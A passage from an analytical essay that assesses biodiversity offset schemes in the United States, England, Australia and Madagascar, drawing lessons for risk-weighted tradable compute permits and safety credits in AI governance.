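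Inkinen and colleagues estimated the real share of new wetland and applied it to the credits that developers used between 2012 and 2020. One method gave an average net loss of 893 acres a year, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 289 to 1,497. Another gave 1,285 acres, with a range of 924 to 1,645. Maron and colleagues report a shortfall of about 1,600 acres a year, citing a 2022 version of the same study. These figures exclude damage that developers themselves or fee programmes offset.

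A smaller area of wetland could in theory do as much good if the improvements were large enough. The images do not measure ecological quality, so they cannot show whether this happened. Inkinen and colleagues regard their estimates as optimistic because the calculation assumes that a new acre is as good as a lost one, which they think is unlikely. Tillman and Matthews (2023) report in *Evaluating the ability of wetland mitigation banks to replace plant species* that ecologists rarely test whether new and lost wetlands are equivalent.

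The price of land explains much of the pattern. Banks turn fields into wetland where farmland is cheap and improve existing wetlands where it is expensive. They chose the cheapest way to earn a credit, as firms in a market are expected to, and regulators had made the two kinds of work interchangeable. Inkinen and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of credits each developer had to buy would roughly have closed the gap. Regulators could also award more credits for new wetland than for improvements. Either change would be simple to write into the rules, but the evidence for it came more than thirty years after the government adopted the goal of no net loss. Inkinen and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to evaluate that goal across the whole programme.

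### Flood protection moves to the countryside

Wetlands protect nearby property by absorbing floodwater, so moving them changes who is protected. Vaz and colleagues compared about 28,000 damaged sites with the banks that could have supplied credits for them. Developers mostly destroyed wetlands near towns, while banks restored them in the countryside, where land is cheaper.

| Average | Damaged sites | Bank sites |
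|---|---|---|
| Land value per hectare | $155,780 | $26,800 |
| Floods recorded, 2002–2019 | 28.8 | 15.0 |
| Value of flood protection per hectare per year | $7,130 | $2,280 |

Replacing the lost flood protection would take 3.13 acres of restored wetland for each acre destroyed, which is the first value divided by the second. Regulators typically require between 1 and 3 acres. Where the Corps chose a bank even though the developer's own site offered better value, the necessary ratio was 10 to 1. These estimates come from insurance claims that mainly cover homes and businesses, so they probably understate the value of rural wetlands to farms. Counting floods instead avoids that problem and also shows that the damaged sites gave more protection.

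Credit assessments may record how much water a wetland can hold, but they do not directly measure the value of the homes it protects. Vaz and colleagues also found that the Corps chose banks more often where banks had a cost advantage. Federal rules require the Corps to consider both cost and flood protection, but the study found no reliable sign that flood protection affected its choices.

In *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, Aronoff and Rafey (2023) estimate the private gains and flood damage from wetland offset trading in Florida. Compared with conserving the wetlands, trading between 1995 and 2020 created a net surplus of $2.4 billion for buyers and sellers, but it also caused new flood damage. A tax that varied with local flood risk would have prevented $1.6 billion of that damage and preserved more than two-thirds of the private gains. The tax is a plausible remedy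 because economists can estimate flood damage in dollars. It would do less for losses that have no such estimate, such as a wetland's rare plants or its importance to a town's residents.

### England's formula

England made biodiversity net gain compulsory in 2024, under the Environment Act 2021. Most developments must leave biodiversity at least 10 per cent higher than they found it, as measured by an official formula. For habitat that already exists, the formula is:

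**units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance**

For habitat that a developer or landowner creates, the calculation also includes three multipliers, all of which can reduce the score:

**units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance × difficulty × delay × distance**

The scores below come from Defra's *Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), which the environment department last revised in June 2026.

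| Factor | What it describes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | How rare and rich in species this type of habitat is | 0 to 8 |
| Condition | How close the habitat is to its best ecological state | Usually 1 (poor) to 3 (good) |
| Strategic significance | Whether a local plan wants this habitat in this place | 1 to 1.15 |
| Difficulty | How uncertain the methods of creating the habitat are | Set by the official calculator |
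| Delay | How long the habitat takes to reach its target condition | Set by the official calculator |
| Distance | Whether an off-site gain is in the same area as the loss, a neighbouring area or further away | 1, 0.75 or 0.5 |

Suppose a developer plans to build over 2 hectares of grassland. The grassland has medium distinctiveness (scored 4), moderate condition (2) and low strategic significance (1), so it contains 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units. A 10 per cent gain requires 17.6 units after development. If nothing of value survives on the site, the developer must find all 17.6 elsewhere.

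A local farmer offers to convert a field that now scores 2 units per hectare into grassland like the one the developer will destroy, which scores 8. Suppose the multipliers for difficulty and delay together reduce the 8 to 6. Subtracting the 2 units the field already had leaves a gain of 4 units per hectare, and the developer needs 4.4 hectares. If the farm were in a neighbouring area, each hectare would supply only 3 units and the developer would need about 5.9 hectares. If it were further away, the developer would need 8.8 hectares.

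The rules also restrict which habitats can replace each other. For the first 16 units, the developer must provide grassland of medium distinctiveness or any habitat from a higher band. The remaining 1.6 units can come from any habitat that the calculator measures by area. If the lost grassland had been of high distinctiveness, the first 16 units would have had to be the same type of grassland. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate units, so extra grassland cannot make up for a lost hedge. As a last resort, a developer that cannot find enough units can buy statutory credits from the government. This resembles the American in-lieu fee.

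### What the units leave out

Multiplying the scores together discards information. Sixteen units could describe any of these sites:

| Area | Distinctiveness | Condition | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hectares | Low (2) | Poor (1) | 16 |
| 2 hectares | Medium (4) | Moderate (2) | 16 |
| 1 hectare | Very high (8) | Moderate (2) | 16 |

Nobody can tell from the total which site it describes. The trading rules restore some of this information by requiring the developer to state the habitat type as well as the number of units. They prevent a developer from replacing the third site with the first, but they allow trades in the other direction, in which a small area of better habitat replaces a large area of worse habitat. Defra asks developers to maintain the extent of habitat, but its formula sets no minimum area. Defra warns in its guide that the total area of woodland will fall if developers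 make up for lost woodland only by improving other woods, and American wetlands shrank in this way.

The assessor scores the type and condition of the habitat and does not count the animals living there. Two meadows with the same scores are worth the same number of units, even if only one has a colony of rare bees. Separate laws may still protect the bees. The formula also leaves out the people who walk in a meadow and the houses it protects from flooding.

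In its guide, Defra calls biodiversity units "a proxy for biodiversity" and says the metric cannot replace expert advice. A proxy can be good enough for comparing two designs for the same housing estate. Its accuracy matters more when the unit total determines whether a developer has met a legal duty, because the developer then has a reason to look for the cheapest habitat that scores well.

England keeps some habitats out of the market. Officials class ancient woodland, for example, as irreplaceable, and the calculator gives no figure for its loss. The developer must agree separate compensation with the planning authority, and none of it counts towards the 10 per cent gain. This rule would cover a wood as old as Smithy Wood. That partly answers O'Neill's objection, because the developer could not claim to have replaced the wood with units from elsewhere. The wood's survival would still depend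 on planning policy and on whether officials refuse permission.

### Most gains stay on the building site

England's market is small because developers rarely need it. Bull, citing Rampling and colleagues (2024), reports that only about 7 per cent of the required units come from other sites. Developers provide nearly all the rest where they build, for instance by planting trees and sowing wildflowers between the houses. The 2024 study appeared in the year the policy became compulsory, so the share may have changed since.

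On-site gains are harder to enforce. A developer earns units for the condition a meadow should reach years later, discounted for difficulty and delay. By then the houses have new owners, and if they mow the meadow into a lawn, the gain is lost unless the planning authority notices and acts. An authority may have to check hundreds of these sites. American regulators had the same trouble with developers' own wetlands, which is partly why they turned to banks. Banks must also meet performance standards before they can sell their credits, so they lose income if a project fails.

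Multipliers can allow for meadows that fail despite honest effort, but they are a poor remedy for missing enforcement, because a developer who expects no inspection may never sow the meadow. Maron and colleagues report that weak governance and a lack of resources have led to systemic compliance failures in offset schemes around the world. They add that monitoring and enforcement are a substantial part of an offset's cost, which gives the firms that pay for offsets a reason to oppose both.

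### Exemptions remove the buyers

The UK government has since reduced the number of developers in England that must take part. From May to July 2025 it consulted on changes that included a much higher size threshold for inclusion. Bull thinks the original proposals would have eliminated demand for off-site units, because the developers who need them typically have small sites, which have little room for both buildings and habitat.

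On 6 August 2026 the government exempted sites of up to 0.2 hectares (about half an acre) from the scheme. *Small sites, big losses* (2026), by the campaign group Bristol Tree Forum, examined 505 biodiversity gain plans from 59 planning authorities and found that the exemption removes roughly half of all development sites. The share of habitat affected must be much lower, since these are the smallest sites. FarmingUK's *Smaller farm buildings to escape mandatory BNG assessments* (2026) reports that farmers could put up small buildings without an assessment, but those who hoped to sell units will have fewer customers.

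In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced a larger exemption, for housing on previously developed (brownfield) sites of up to 1.5 hectares. Supporters of such exemptions want more homes, and Eichler (2026), in *Biodiversity rule changes could unlock London homes, think tank says*, reports a claim that dropping the requirement on London's brownfield sites could allow hundreds of thousands to be built. The bird charity RSPB, in *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026), objects that the exemption applies regardless of a site's value to nature, and gives the example of Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery where 3,200 species now live. An exemption based on size and past use relies on even less information about a site than the formula, which would at least require a survey.

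In August 2026 the government's new national planning policy also told local authorities not to adopt local plans that required gains above 10 per cent. The Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* says that the group threatened legal action in September and later obtained a clarification that authorities' powers had not changed. Meanwhile, the government is extending net gain to nationally significant infrastructure, such as large energy and transport schemes, and in August it published guidance for their developers, *Biodiversity net gain* (2026). These projects could replace some of the demand that the market has lost.

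### What the two markets depend on

Both markets trade in habitat that people can see. Inkinen and colleagues could check 400 banks from satellite images, and a surveyor can return to an English meadow to check whether the wildflowers grew. These checks miss a great deal, but they can catch a seller who did no work. An inspector of a safety credit could confirm that a hospital had repaired its software, but not how many attacks the repair had prevented.

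With an official unit, each buyer and seller don't have to agree on how to measure nature. Both benefit from lenient scoring, because it lowers the developer's costs and raises the landowner's income. Neither has much reason to complain about a bad unit, so the regulator has to find the errors itself or rely on outside researchers.

Those researchers need records of both the credits and the damage. Without both, nobody could have shown that the losses exceeded the gains. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Rafey explained that he and Aronoff had the full ledger of offset transactions in Florida and the contracts for every restoration project. The national register is less complete, and Maron and colleagues complain of missing files and inconsistent data. Information about the damage was harder to get than information about the credits. Inkinen and colleagues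 had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the figures for 2014 and 2015 were incomplete.

Finally, both markets depend on an authority that can refuse permission to build. Few developers would buy habitat credits if they could build without them, and each exemption in England removes potential buyers even though the habitat for sale is unchanged. Similarly, if an AI developer could release a model without safety credits, it would have little reason to buy any, and no one would have much reason to spend years producing them.

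## Credits for averted losses in Australia and Madagascar

American wetland banks and English landowners mostly sell habitat they have created or improved, so an inspector can look for the change. Australian developers have more often paid to protect existing vegetation. The gain from such an averted-loss offset is the damage it prevents, so the number of credits depends on a forecast of what would have happened without it. Many safety credits would take the same form, because the benefit of securing a hospital's network depends on attacks that might never have happened.

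### What a gloomy forecast is worth

Maron and colleagues give the example of a site with a 50 per cent chance of destruction, where protection might be worth half the site's value. Protecting 100 hectares of forest at that risk would earn credit for 50 hectares.

Protecting a forest earns no credit, however, if the law would have required whoever destroyed it to replace it. The ecologist Philip Gibbons (2017), in *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales*, asks whether a state can assume continuing losses from development when its policy is no net loss. To be consistent, the state could count only losses that its offset rules don't cover, such as illegal clearing.

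The developer who buys credits and the landowner who sells them both benefit when the forecast overestimates forest loss, and neither is harmed by the error. Suppose a developer owes 50 hectares. If the regulator accepts that half of a forest would have disappeared, the developer has to protect 100 hectares. If the true risk is 10 per cent, it should protect 500. The landowner earns 50 credits for each 100 hectares instead of 10.

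The forecast can also be wrong when everyone is honest. Landowners choose which sites to offer, and the cheapest land to protect is land that nobody was going to clear. A regional average then overstates the risk of clearing at the sites that enter the scheme. Researchers can check for this only by comparing protected sites with similar unprotected ones.

### New South Wales

Over ten years of offsetting in New South Wales, officials approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation, and the scheme established 83,459 hectares of offsets, or 3.8 hectares for each hectare cleared. Even so, Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues estimate in *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting* that the policy will take 146 years to achieve no net loss of area.

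The reason is that averted losses made up 82 per cent of the offset area, and the policy overestimated how fast they would accrue. It assumed, according to Gibbons, that unprotected vegetation would disappear at 0.50 per cent a year, but the actual rate was 0.13 per cent. To show the effect, the table gives the area a developer would have to protect to make up for one cleared hectare within 20 years, if protection stopped all further loss.

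| Annual loss without protection | Share of the site saved after 20 years | Hectares to protect per hectare cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 2.6% | 39 |
| 0.50% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1.00% | 18.2% | 5.5 |

An error of about a third of a percentage point a year thus nearly quadruples the land a developer ought to protect.

The estimate of 146 years is uncertain because it relies on the region's long-term rate of clearing rather than the risk at each offset site. It may be too optimistic because, as Gibbons notes, offsets for developments on flat, fertile land tended to be on steeper, poorer land, which farmers have less reason to clear.

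The scheme also assessed habitat quality and predicted gains in 10 of 14 attributes. Its overall gain in quality came from substituting features that are easy to restore, such as seedlings, for ones that are hard to restore, such as mature trees. A single score hid this substitution, as England's biodiversity units can. Gibbons recommends counting and trading the attributes separately.

The state's later scheme relies less openly on averted loss but has a similar timing problem. Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues (2025), in *Five years of offsetting native vegetation*, examined 1,395 assessments from 2017 to 2023. On average, developers provided 4.9 hectares for each hectare they damaged. Active restoration, such as planting, supplied only 7 per cent of the credits, and most of the gains depended on managing threats to existing vegetation. Under the scheme, gains should build up over 20 years,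 while the losses are immediate and permanent. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the gains are unlikely to catch up while development continues.

### Victoria

The evaluation in Victoria used a stronger design. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) used satellite data to track tree and shrub cover from 2008 to 2018 on 196 parcels that had become offsets by 2008. Woody vegetation already covered more than 95 per cent of 142 parcels, so protection could affect its area there only by averting losses. The other 54 had room for regrowth.

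The researchers compared these parcels with two other groups. They chose the first from 364,290 other parcels, matching on features such as rainfall, slope, soil and distance from roads. The second belonged to owners who joined the scheme only in 2017–2019. People who volunteer for conservation might have looked after their land anyway, and comparing early volunteers with later ones partly allows for this.

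| Type of offset | Compared with similar parcels | Compared with later volunteers' land |
|---|---|---|
| Averted loss (2,702 hectares) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Regeneration (501 hectares) | Cover grew by 2.75 percentage points more a year, about 138 hectares over ten years | Cover grew by 1.5 percentage points more a year, about 74 hectares over ten years |

On the averted-loss sites, cover rose by 0.2 percentage points over the decade, while on similar parcels it fell by 1.3. That difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and if it was real, it amounts to only about 40 hectares. Protection does seem to have mattered at seven sites, which kept cover that their matched parcels lost, in each case more than a tenth of the site's cover. But in 47 per cent of the pairs there was no difference, and the scheme gave credits for those sites too.

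The regeneration result is also fragile. The gain relative to later volunteers' land disappears when the researchers exclude one landholding, which burned completely in the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires. Trees can grow back quickly after a fire even if no credits are sold.

Vegetation cover increased on the offset sites, but much of the increase would have happened anyway because vegetation was recovering across Victoria after a long drought ended in 2010. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the scheme look like a success.

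zu Ermgassen and colleagues could not match the offsets to the clearing they were meant to balance. One government document reports 245 hectares cleared in about a year, which is more than their highest estimate of the offsets' gains over a decade, 180 hectares. They consider a net gain unlikely. The satellite data could not measure the condition of the vegetation, however, and the clearing figure includes grassland, which the study left out.

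Victoria's scoring rules favoured the offsets that achieved least. Landowners received some units for "prior management" as an incentive to join, though these units corresponded to no ecological gain. Landowners also earned more for keeping existing vegetation than for growing new vegetation, because the government reasoned that restored habitat functions less well and may fail. The scoring ignored the fact that regrowth is much more likely to be additional.

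A forecast of decline can even be wrong about the direction of change. Maron and colleagues cite a study of Californian banks for threatened species, which concluded that some may have prevented improvements that would otherwise have occurred.

### The Ambatovy mine

The best evidence in favour of averted-loss offsets comes from Ambatovy, a large nickel and cobalt mine in the rainforests of eastern Madagascar. The mine cleared or badly degraded 2,064 hectares of natural forest. To make up for this, the company set aside four areas totalling 28,740 hectares, where small-scale farmers were clearing forest to grow crops. It worked with conservation groups to pay for monitoring, community forest associations, environmental education and other sources of income. Police sometimes helped to enforce the restrictions.

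Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues (2022), in *On track to achieve no net loss of forest*, compared plots of forest in the offset areas with similar plots elsewhere in the former province, before and after protection. They estimate that protection reduced deforestation by 58 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 73. By January 2020 protection had saved 1,644 hectares, or 79 per cent of the forest the mine destroyed. At that pace the offsets would have made up for the whole loss by the end of 2021.

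The 79 per cent estimate has a wide range, from 33 to 151 per cent, which puts the date of no net loss anywhere between 2018 and 2033. But the finding that the offsets reduced deforestation overall held in 106 of 116 alternative versions of the analysis. The researchers also found no sign that farmers had moved their clearing to land within 10 kilometres of the offsets.

Most of the benefit came from one area, Ankerana, where protection cut deforestation by an estimated 96 per cent. Protection had no significant effect in a second area and saved only 26 hectares in a third, because the mining company had been restricting access there for years. The researchers could not assess the fourth area separately, because clearing there had followed a different trend before protection began.

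Ambatovy did not inflate its baseline. It assumed lower deforestation rates than Devenish and colleagues later estimated, and it took responsibility for every hectare it cleared, without discounting for losses that might have happened anyway. It was also a single, well-funded project with a reputation to protect and lenders to satisfy, whereas state schemes apply standard rules to many small sites.

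Yet the offsets could achieve no net loss only because deforestation in the region was already very high. From 2014 they saved about 265 hectares a year, or 0.9 per cent of the area set aside. In New South Wales, vegetation was disappearing at 0.13 per cent a year, so even perfect protection would have saved only about a seventh as much per hectare. Ambatovy's result is also no net loss only relative to a baseline of continuing deforestation, so the region still ended up with less forest than before.

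The mine may also have contributed to the background rate. It employs about 9,000 people, many of whom moved to the area and probably increased demand for food and charcoal. If that demand led to more clearing, some of the offsets' credit came from preventing damage the mine had helped cause.

Forest area is also a poor measure of how particular species fare. Some of the region's plants and animals live only in small areas, and the company caught and moved priority species before clearing. Devenish and colleagues could not tell whether those species survived well enough to balance the loss. The protection also may not last. The company expects to leave between 2040 and 2050, and if farmers then clear the offset areas, the offsets will only have delayed the losses. People in four nearby communities told other researchers that the benefits they received did not make up for losing access to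 the forest.

### When decline becomes an asset

An averted-loss credit is worth most where habitat is disappearing fastest, which gives people reasons to let the decline continue. Bull, Maron and colleagues (2015), in *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies*, identify four perverse incentives that could arise even under a well-designed policy. A government may entrench or worsen the decline, for example by delaying a ban on clearing that would leave developers with fewer losses to avert. It may also cut its own conservation work and rely on offsets instead. Volunteers may stop looking after a wood once someone else is paid to do it. If companies advertise offsets as gains, the public may think nature is recovering when the offsets at best replace what the same companies destroyed.

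The proposed remedy is to tie baselines to measured trends. *Taming a wicked problem* adds that regulators should revise their forecasts periodically, so an old assumption of decline does not become permanent. In New South Wales, satellite measurements of clearing would have exposed the error. Measurement is harder when the forecast is about other people's decisions, as when an AI developer argues that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model.

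Carbon markets have had the same problem with forecasts. Under a system called REDD+, projects that protect forests sell credits for the emissions they prevent, and companies use the credits to offset their own emissions. Maron and colleagues report that independent evaluations commonly find shortfalls of 75 per cent or more. If a company emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and buys credits for 100 tonnes with a 75 per cent shortfall, 75 tonnes are not offset.

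The projects generally help forests about as much as protected areas do, according to Maron and colleagues, but companies use an exaggerated estimate of that benefit to justify their emissions.

### Australia moves towards restoration

Australia's federal government has its own offset rules, separate from the states'. According to Allens' *Federal environmental reform*, a law firm's guide to the later reforms, an official review led by Graeme Samuel called the federal rules "ineffective" and said they contributed to environmental decline. The government's first attempt at a new standard still measured gains against what would have happened without the project. In 2024 the government also consulted on how to price payments that developers could make instead of offsets.

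A later draft, the Australian Government's *National Environmental Standard (Environmental Offsets) 2025* (2025), instead defined an improvement as a measurable increase in condition relative to a "current baseline". Under that definition, keeping a healthy wood as it is earns no credit, however much it is forecast to decline. Maron and colleagues say England had already drawn this lesson from Australia's experience when it chose a fixed baseline for its own scheme.

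The Conservation Council (2026), commenting on a draft of the standard, describes the change as a shift from averted-loss offsets to rehabilitation. The shift has a drawback, because averted-loss offsets were supposed to help with habitats that are hard to restore. If averted loss no longer earns credit, a developer may have no valid way to offset damage to an old forest, and the mitigation hierarchy would then require the developer to avoid the damage.

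The final standard took legal form on 21 August 2026. The Australian Labor Party's *First National Environmental Standards set amid ongoing EPBC reform* says that offsets must be additional, achieve a net gain, and "protect or restore" the same type of environmental value that the project harmed. The word "protect" may allow some credits for averted losses. The standard applied first to agreements with the states, and the government intended it to cover decisions on individual projects by 1 December 2026.

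Xinhua's *Australia launches new biodiversity restoration method to expand nature repair market* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the government introduced a new method under the national Nature Repair Market. It covers projects that improve and maintain existing native vegetation or restore cleared land, and the government will allow some of these projects to serve as offsets. The market's first method had attracted only four projects. If the market gives credit for maintaining vegetation that was never in danger, it could repeat Victoria's mistake.

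### Paying into a fund instead

The *Environment Protection Reform Act 2025* requires most projects that cause significant residual damage to pass a "net gain test". A developer can pass by securing an offset or by paying a restoration contribution charge into a government-run fund, which an official called the Restoration Contributions Holder spends on restoration. As with American in-lieu fees, the developer can meet its obligation before anyone has produced a gain. The payment counts only as other compensation until the restoration produces a measured gain that balances the loss.

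According to *Proposed EPBC Act reforms summary advice* (2025), the original bill let the fund spend a developer's money on a different species or habitat from the one the project had harmed, as long as the same provision of the law protected both. Developers could also pay for irreversible damage. The Australia Institute's *Payments to destroy* (2025) called this a "free pass" and objected that payments would replace direct, like-for-like offsets.

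Parliament added limits before it passed the bill. *Historic environment reforms* (2025), from the environmental legal centre EDO, notes that developers cannot use the fund for specified threatened species. Allens explains that the minister must rule out payment when a species' official protection statement requires it, and may rule it out for other protected matters. Projects the government declares to be in the national interest can go ahead even if they fail the net gain test.

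The Act also leaves the meaning of "net gain" to regulations. If there are none, the minister decides whether a project achieves it. The Biodiversity Council objects that the test then measures compliance with approval conditions rather than a real-world outcome.

Whether the fund can restore enough habitat will depend on the charge. In September 2026 the environment department (DCCEEW) opened a consultation on how to calculate it, with its *Restoration Contributions Calculator methodology*. With a fixed payment, the developer doesn't have to forecast how much habitat would have disappeared, but the government has to forecast what restoration will cost. If it sets the charge too low, either taxpayers make up the difference or the fund restores less than the developer destroyed.

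## Tradable compute permits weighted by risk

A regulator that caps an activity only has to measure how much of it takes place, so it does not need the forecasts behind averted-loss credits. The European Union has limited carbon emissions this way since 2005. It fixes the total and issues permits to emit, and companies that cut their emissions cheaply can sell spare permits to those that can't. At first regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent.

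Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School according to Tech Policy Press, proposed a similar system for AI in a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. His proposal relies on computing power, or compute, being easy to count, since cloud providers already meter and bill for it. A regulator would use the amount of compute and other signs of the model's future capabilities to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the compute available for those runs over a period and issue tradable permits.

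The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess the developer's safeguards and the scope for misuse, and a developer with a good assessment would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Multipliers in offset schemes usually only increase what a developer owes, but this one could also reduce it. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and evaluation in countries that lack them.

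The article outlines the scheme without giving a size for the cap or a formula for the multiplier. Christoph does not appear to have published a longer version, so the figures in the example below are invented.

### Two developers under a fixed cap

Suppose only two companies, Alder and Birch, train high-stakes models. A regulator gives each 50 permits for the year and requires one permit per unit of compute. The regulator can measure every run, and neither company cheats. Another 20 units would be worth $3 million each to Alder, while Birch would lose only $1 million for each unit it gave up. Both gain if Birch sells Alder 20 permits at $2 million each. Alder then uses 70 units and Birch 30, and the total is still 100.

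An offset scheme does not cap the total. If each company could use as much compute as it liked, provided it bought safety credits for the risk it added, another company could enter and do the same. The account would balance whether it held 100 units each of added risk and credits or 1,000 of each. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the same difference in pollution control. Nobody can create new permits under cap-and-trade, whereas under a credit programme any company that emits less than a baseline earns credits to sell, so the supply of credits can grow without limit and total emissions can rise as companies join.

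This matters most when the measurements are wrong. If safety credits deliver only 70 per cent of their certified gains, companies that add 100 units of risk leave 30 without an offset, and companies that add 1,000 leave 300. Under a simple cap, nobody can raise the total by overstating a gain, because gains don't count towards it. The regulator may have set the cap too high, but it can issue fewer permits the next year.

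A regulator that caps compute gives up the promise of no net loss and accepts whatever risk comes with the compute it allows. This is closer to the agreed limits that Spash and Aslaksen favour than to an offset, because nobody tells the people exposed to the risk that a gain elsewhere has made up for it.

A government can also choose a cap that rises quickly. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, includes cap-and-trade for computing hardware and robots. Under the terms quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, participating countries let production grow fourfold each year, and by 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. Five years of fourfold growth would multiply the limit by about 1,000. The scheme is meant to control the pace of growth,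 and according to Rodriguez and Cox, countries in the scenario use it to hold growth to one doubling a year.

The reviewer expects the countries' shares to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious division to settle on. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) analyses the permits as a tax on capital whose revenue goes to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find this tax harder to evade than most, because they would have to buy the permits before building anything.

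### How the multiplier loosens the cap

Now suppose evaluators give Alder a multiplier of 0.5 for its strong safeguards and Birch a multiplier of 1.25. A company may use as much compute as its permits divided by its multiplier. After the same trade, Alder's 70 permits cover 140 units of compute and Birch's 30 permits cover 24.

The table also shows total risk, assuming that risk rises in proportion to compute and that a correct multiplier gives the risk per unit. The last column shows what happens if the evaluators were too generous and Alder's multiplier should have been 0.8.

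| Rule | Alder's compute | Birch's compute | Total compute | Total risk if both multipliers are right | Total risk if Alder's should be 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permit per unit | 70 | 30 | 100 | 72.5 | 93.5 |
| Permits weighted by risk | 140 | 24 | 164 | 100 | 142 |

The regulator has issued the same 100 permits, but total compute has risen from 100 units to 164. If Alder bought every permit, total compute would be 200. Once the multiplier can fall below 1, the permits limit only compute weighted by assessed risk, and the weights depend on the evaluators' judgement. The cap is then not the limit on compute that Christoph describes.

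The multiplier therefore brings back the equivalence that a simple cap avoids. Safeguards that halve Alder's multiplier count as much as halving its compute. As long as Alder applies them to its own models, this is reduction under the mitigation hierarchy. But suppose Alder needs only 50 units of compute, which it can cover with 25 permits, and sells its other 25 permits to Birch, whose compute then rises from 40 units to 60. Alder's certified safeguards now allow extra risk from Birch's models, as an offset would.

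Even with accurate multipliers, total risk in the example is higher under the weighted system, because the companies use the permits freed up by Alder's safeguards to train larger models. The regulator could issue fewer permits or set a separate limit on unweighted compute. It could also allow multipliers above 1 but not below it, so that 100 permits could never cover more than 100 units. But a developer already at 1 would then save no permits by improving its safeguards. Christoph wants the multiplier because it gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, while a simple cap only gives them a reason to use less compute.

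A multiplier is also harder to check than compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and the use of specified safety tests among the claims a verification system might cover. An inspector with access to the hardware records could confirm that a run used 70 units, but a safety test might not reveal how much risk the safeguards removed. A single multiplier, like an English biodiversity unit, also would not show which dangers a developer had guarded against.

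Christoph's precedent is banking, where regulators require a bank to fund more of a risky loan with its owners' money, known as capital. He accepts that those rules involve similar problems of measurement and gaming, but concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. A wrong risk weight can also be costly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks held highly rated mortgage securities that required little capital and later lost a great deal of money.

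### When less compute goes further

Christoph writes, "Compute is not harm," and presents permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. Compute differs greatly from carbon dioxide as a measure of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and a more efficient factory emits less per product, whereas a more efficient training method lets a developer build a more capable model with the same compute.

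If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years 100 units of compute would achieve what once took 800. To hold capabilities steady, the regulator would have to cut a cap of 100 units to 50, then 25, then 12.5. The cap would also encourage these improvements by making compute expensive. Bornstein and Bedi describe how US export controls limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and how the Chinese company DeepSeek responded with designs that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. They consider this a success because they want AI to be efficient, but the same response would let developers get around a cap meant to limit dangerous capabilities.

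The same objection came up when the AI Futures Project announced its scenario online. One critic argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so governments should restrict the publication of new methods. Defenders replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant attributed about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress to growth in compute, which would mean that a cap also slows algorithmic progress. Someone else guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving. These estimates are informal, but under any of them a fixed cap would delay dangerous capabilities without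 ruling them out.

Training compute is also only part of what makes an AI system capable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. They point out that a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, and they warn that rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date.

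A regulator could count all the compute used to develop and run a model, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests. This would be more intrusive, because officials would have to learn what the compute was for. Christoph already worries that monitoring could become a tool for government surveillance of private innovation. Counting everything could also discourage caution. If safety tests used up permits, for example, a developer could save money by testing less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for counting rules that are hard to game and don't discourage responsible risk management.

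LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute is one of the best measures currently available for identifying models that may be dangerous and need closer scrutiny. This is a more modest use of compute than Christoph's. An official who reviews every model above a threshold can look at other evidence before acting. Under a permit system, the compute count itself determines how much a developer may train and how much it pays, so the developer has more to gain from exploiting the gaps.

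### Splitting a training run

Christoph also expects developers to try to split their work to stay below the threshold for permits. Suppose the threshold is 10 units. A developer could train a model with 9 units, stop, and later continue training it with another 9. Neither run would need permits unless the rules added connected runs together.

A developer could also spread a single training run across many sites. Regulators can find the largest data centres from their power use and satellite images. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that new training methods could let developers combine smaller sites that each fall below the monitoring threshold. Heat and electricity use would no longer reveal these sites, so regulators would have to rely on network monitoring and in-person inspections.

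Ordinary consumer computers are a less likely loophole for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist the 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers that such a project would need. If production of consumer hardware heads towards twice its current level, the scenario's fallback is to cap that production too, or to redesign the chips so they can't train AI.

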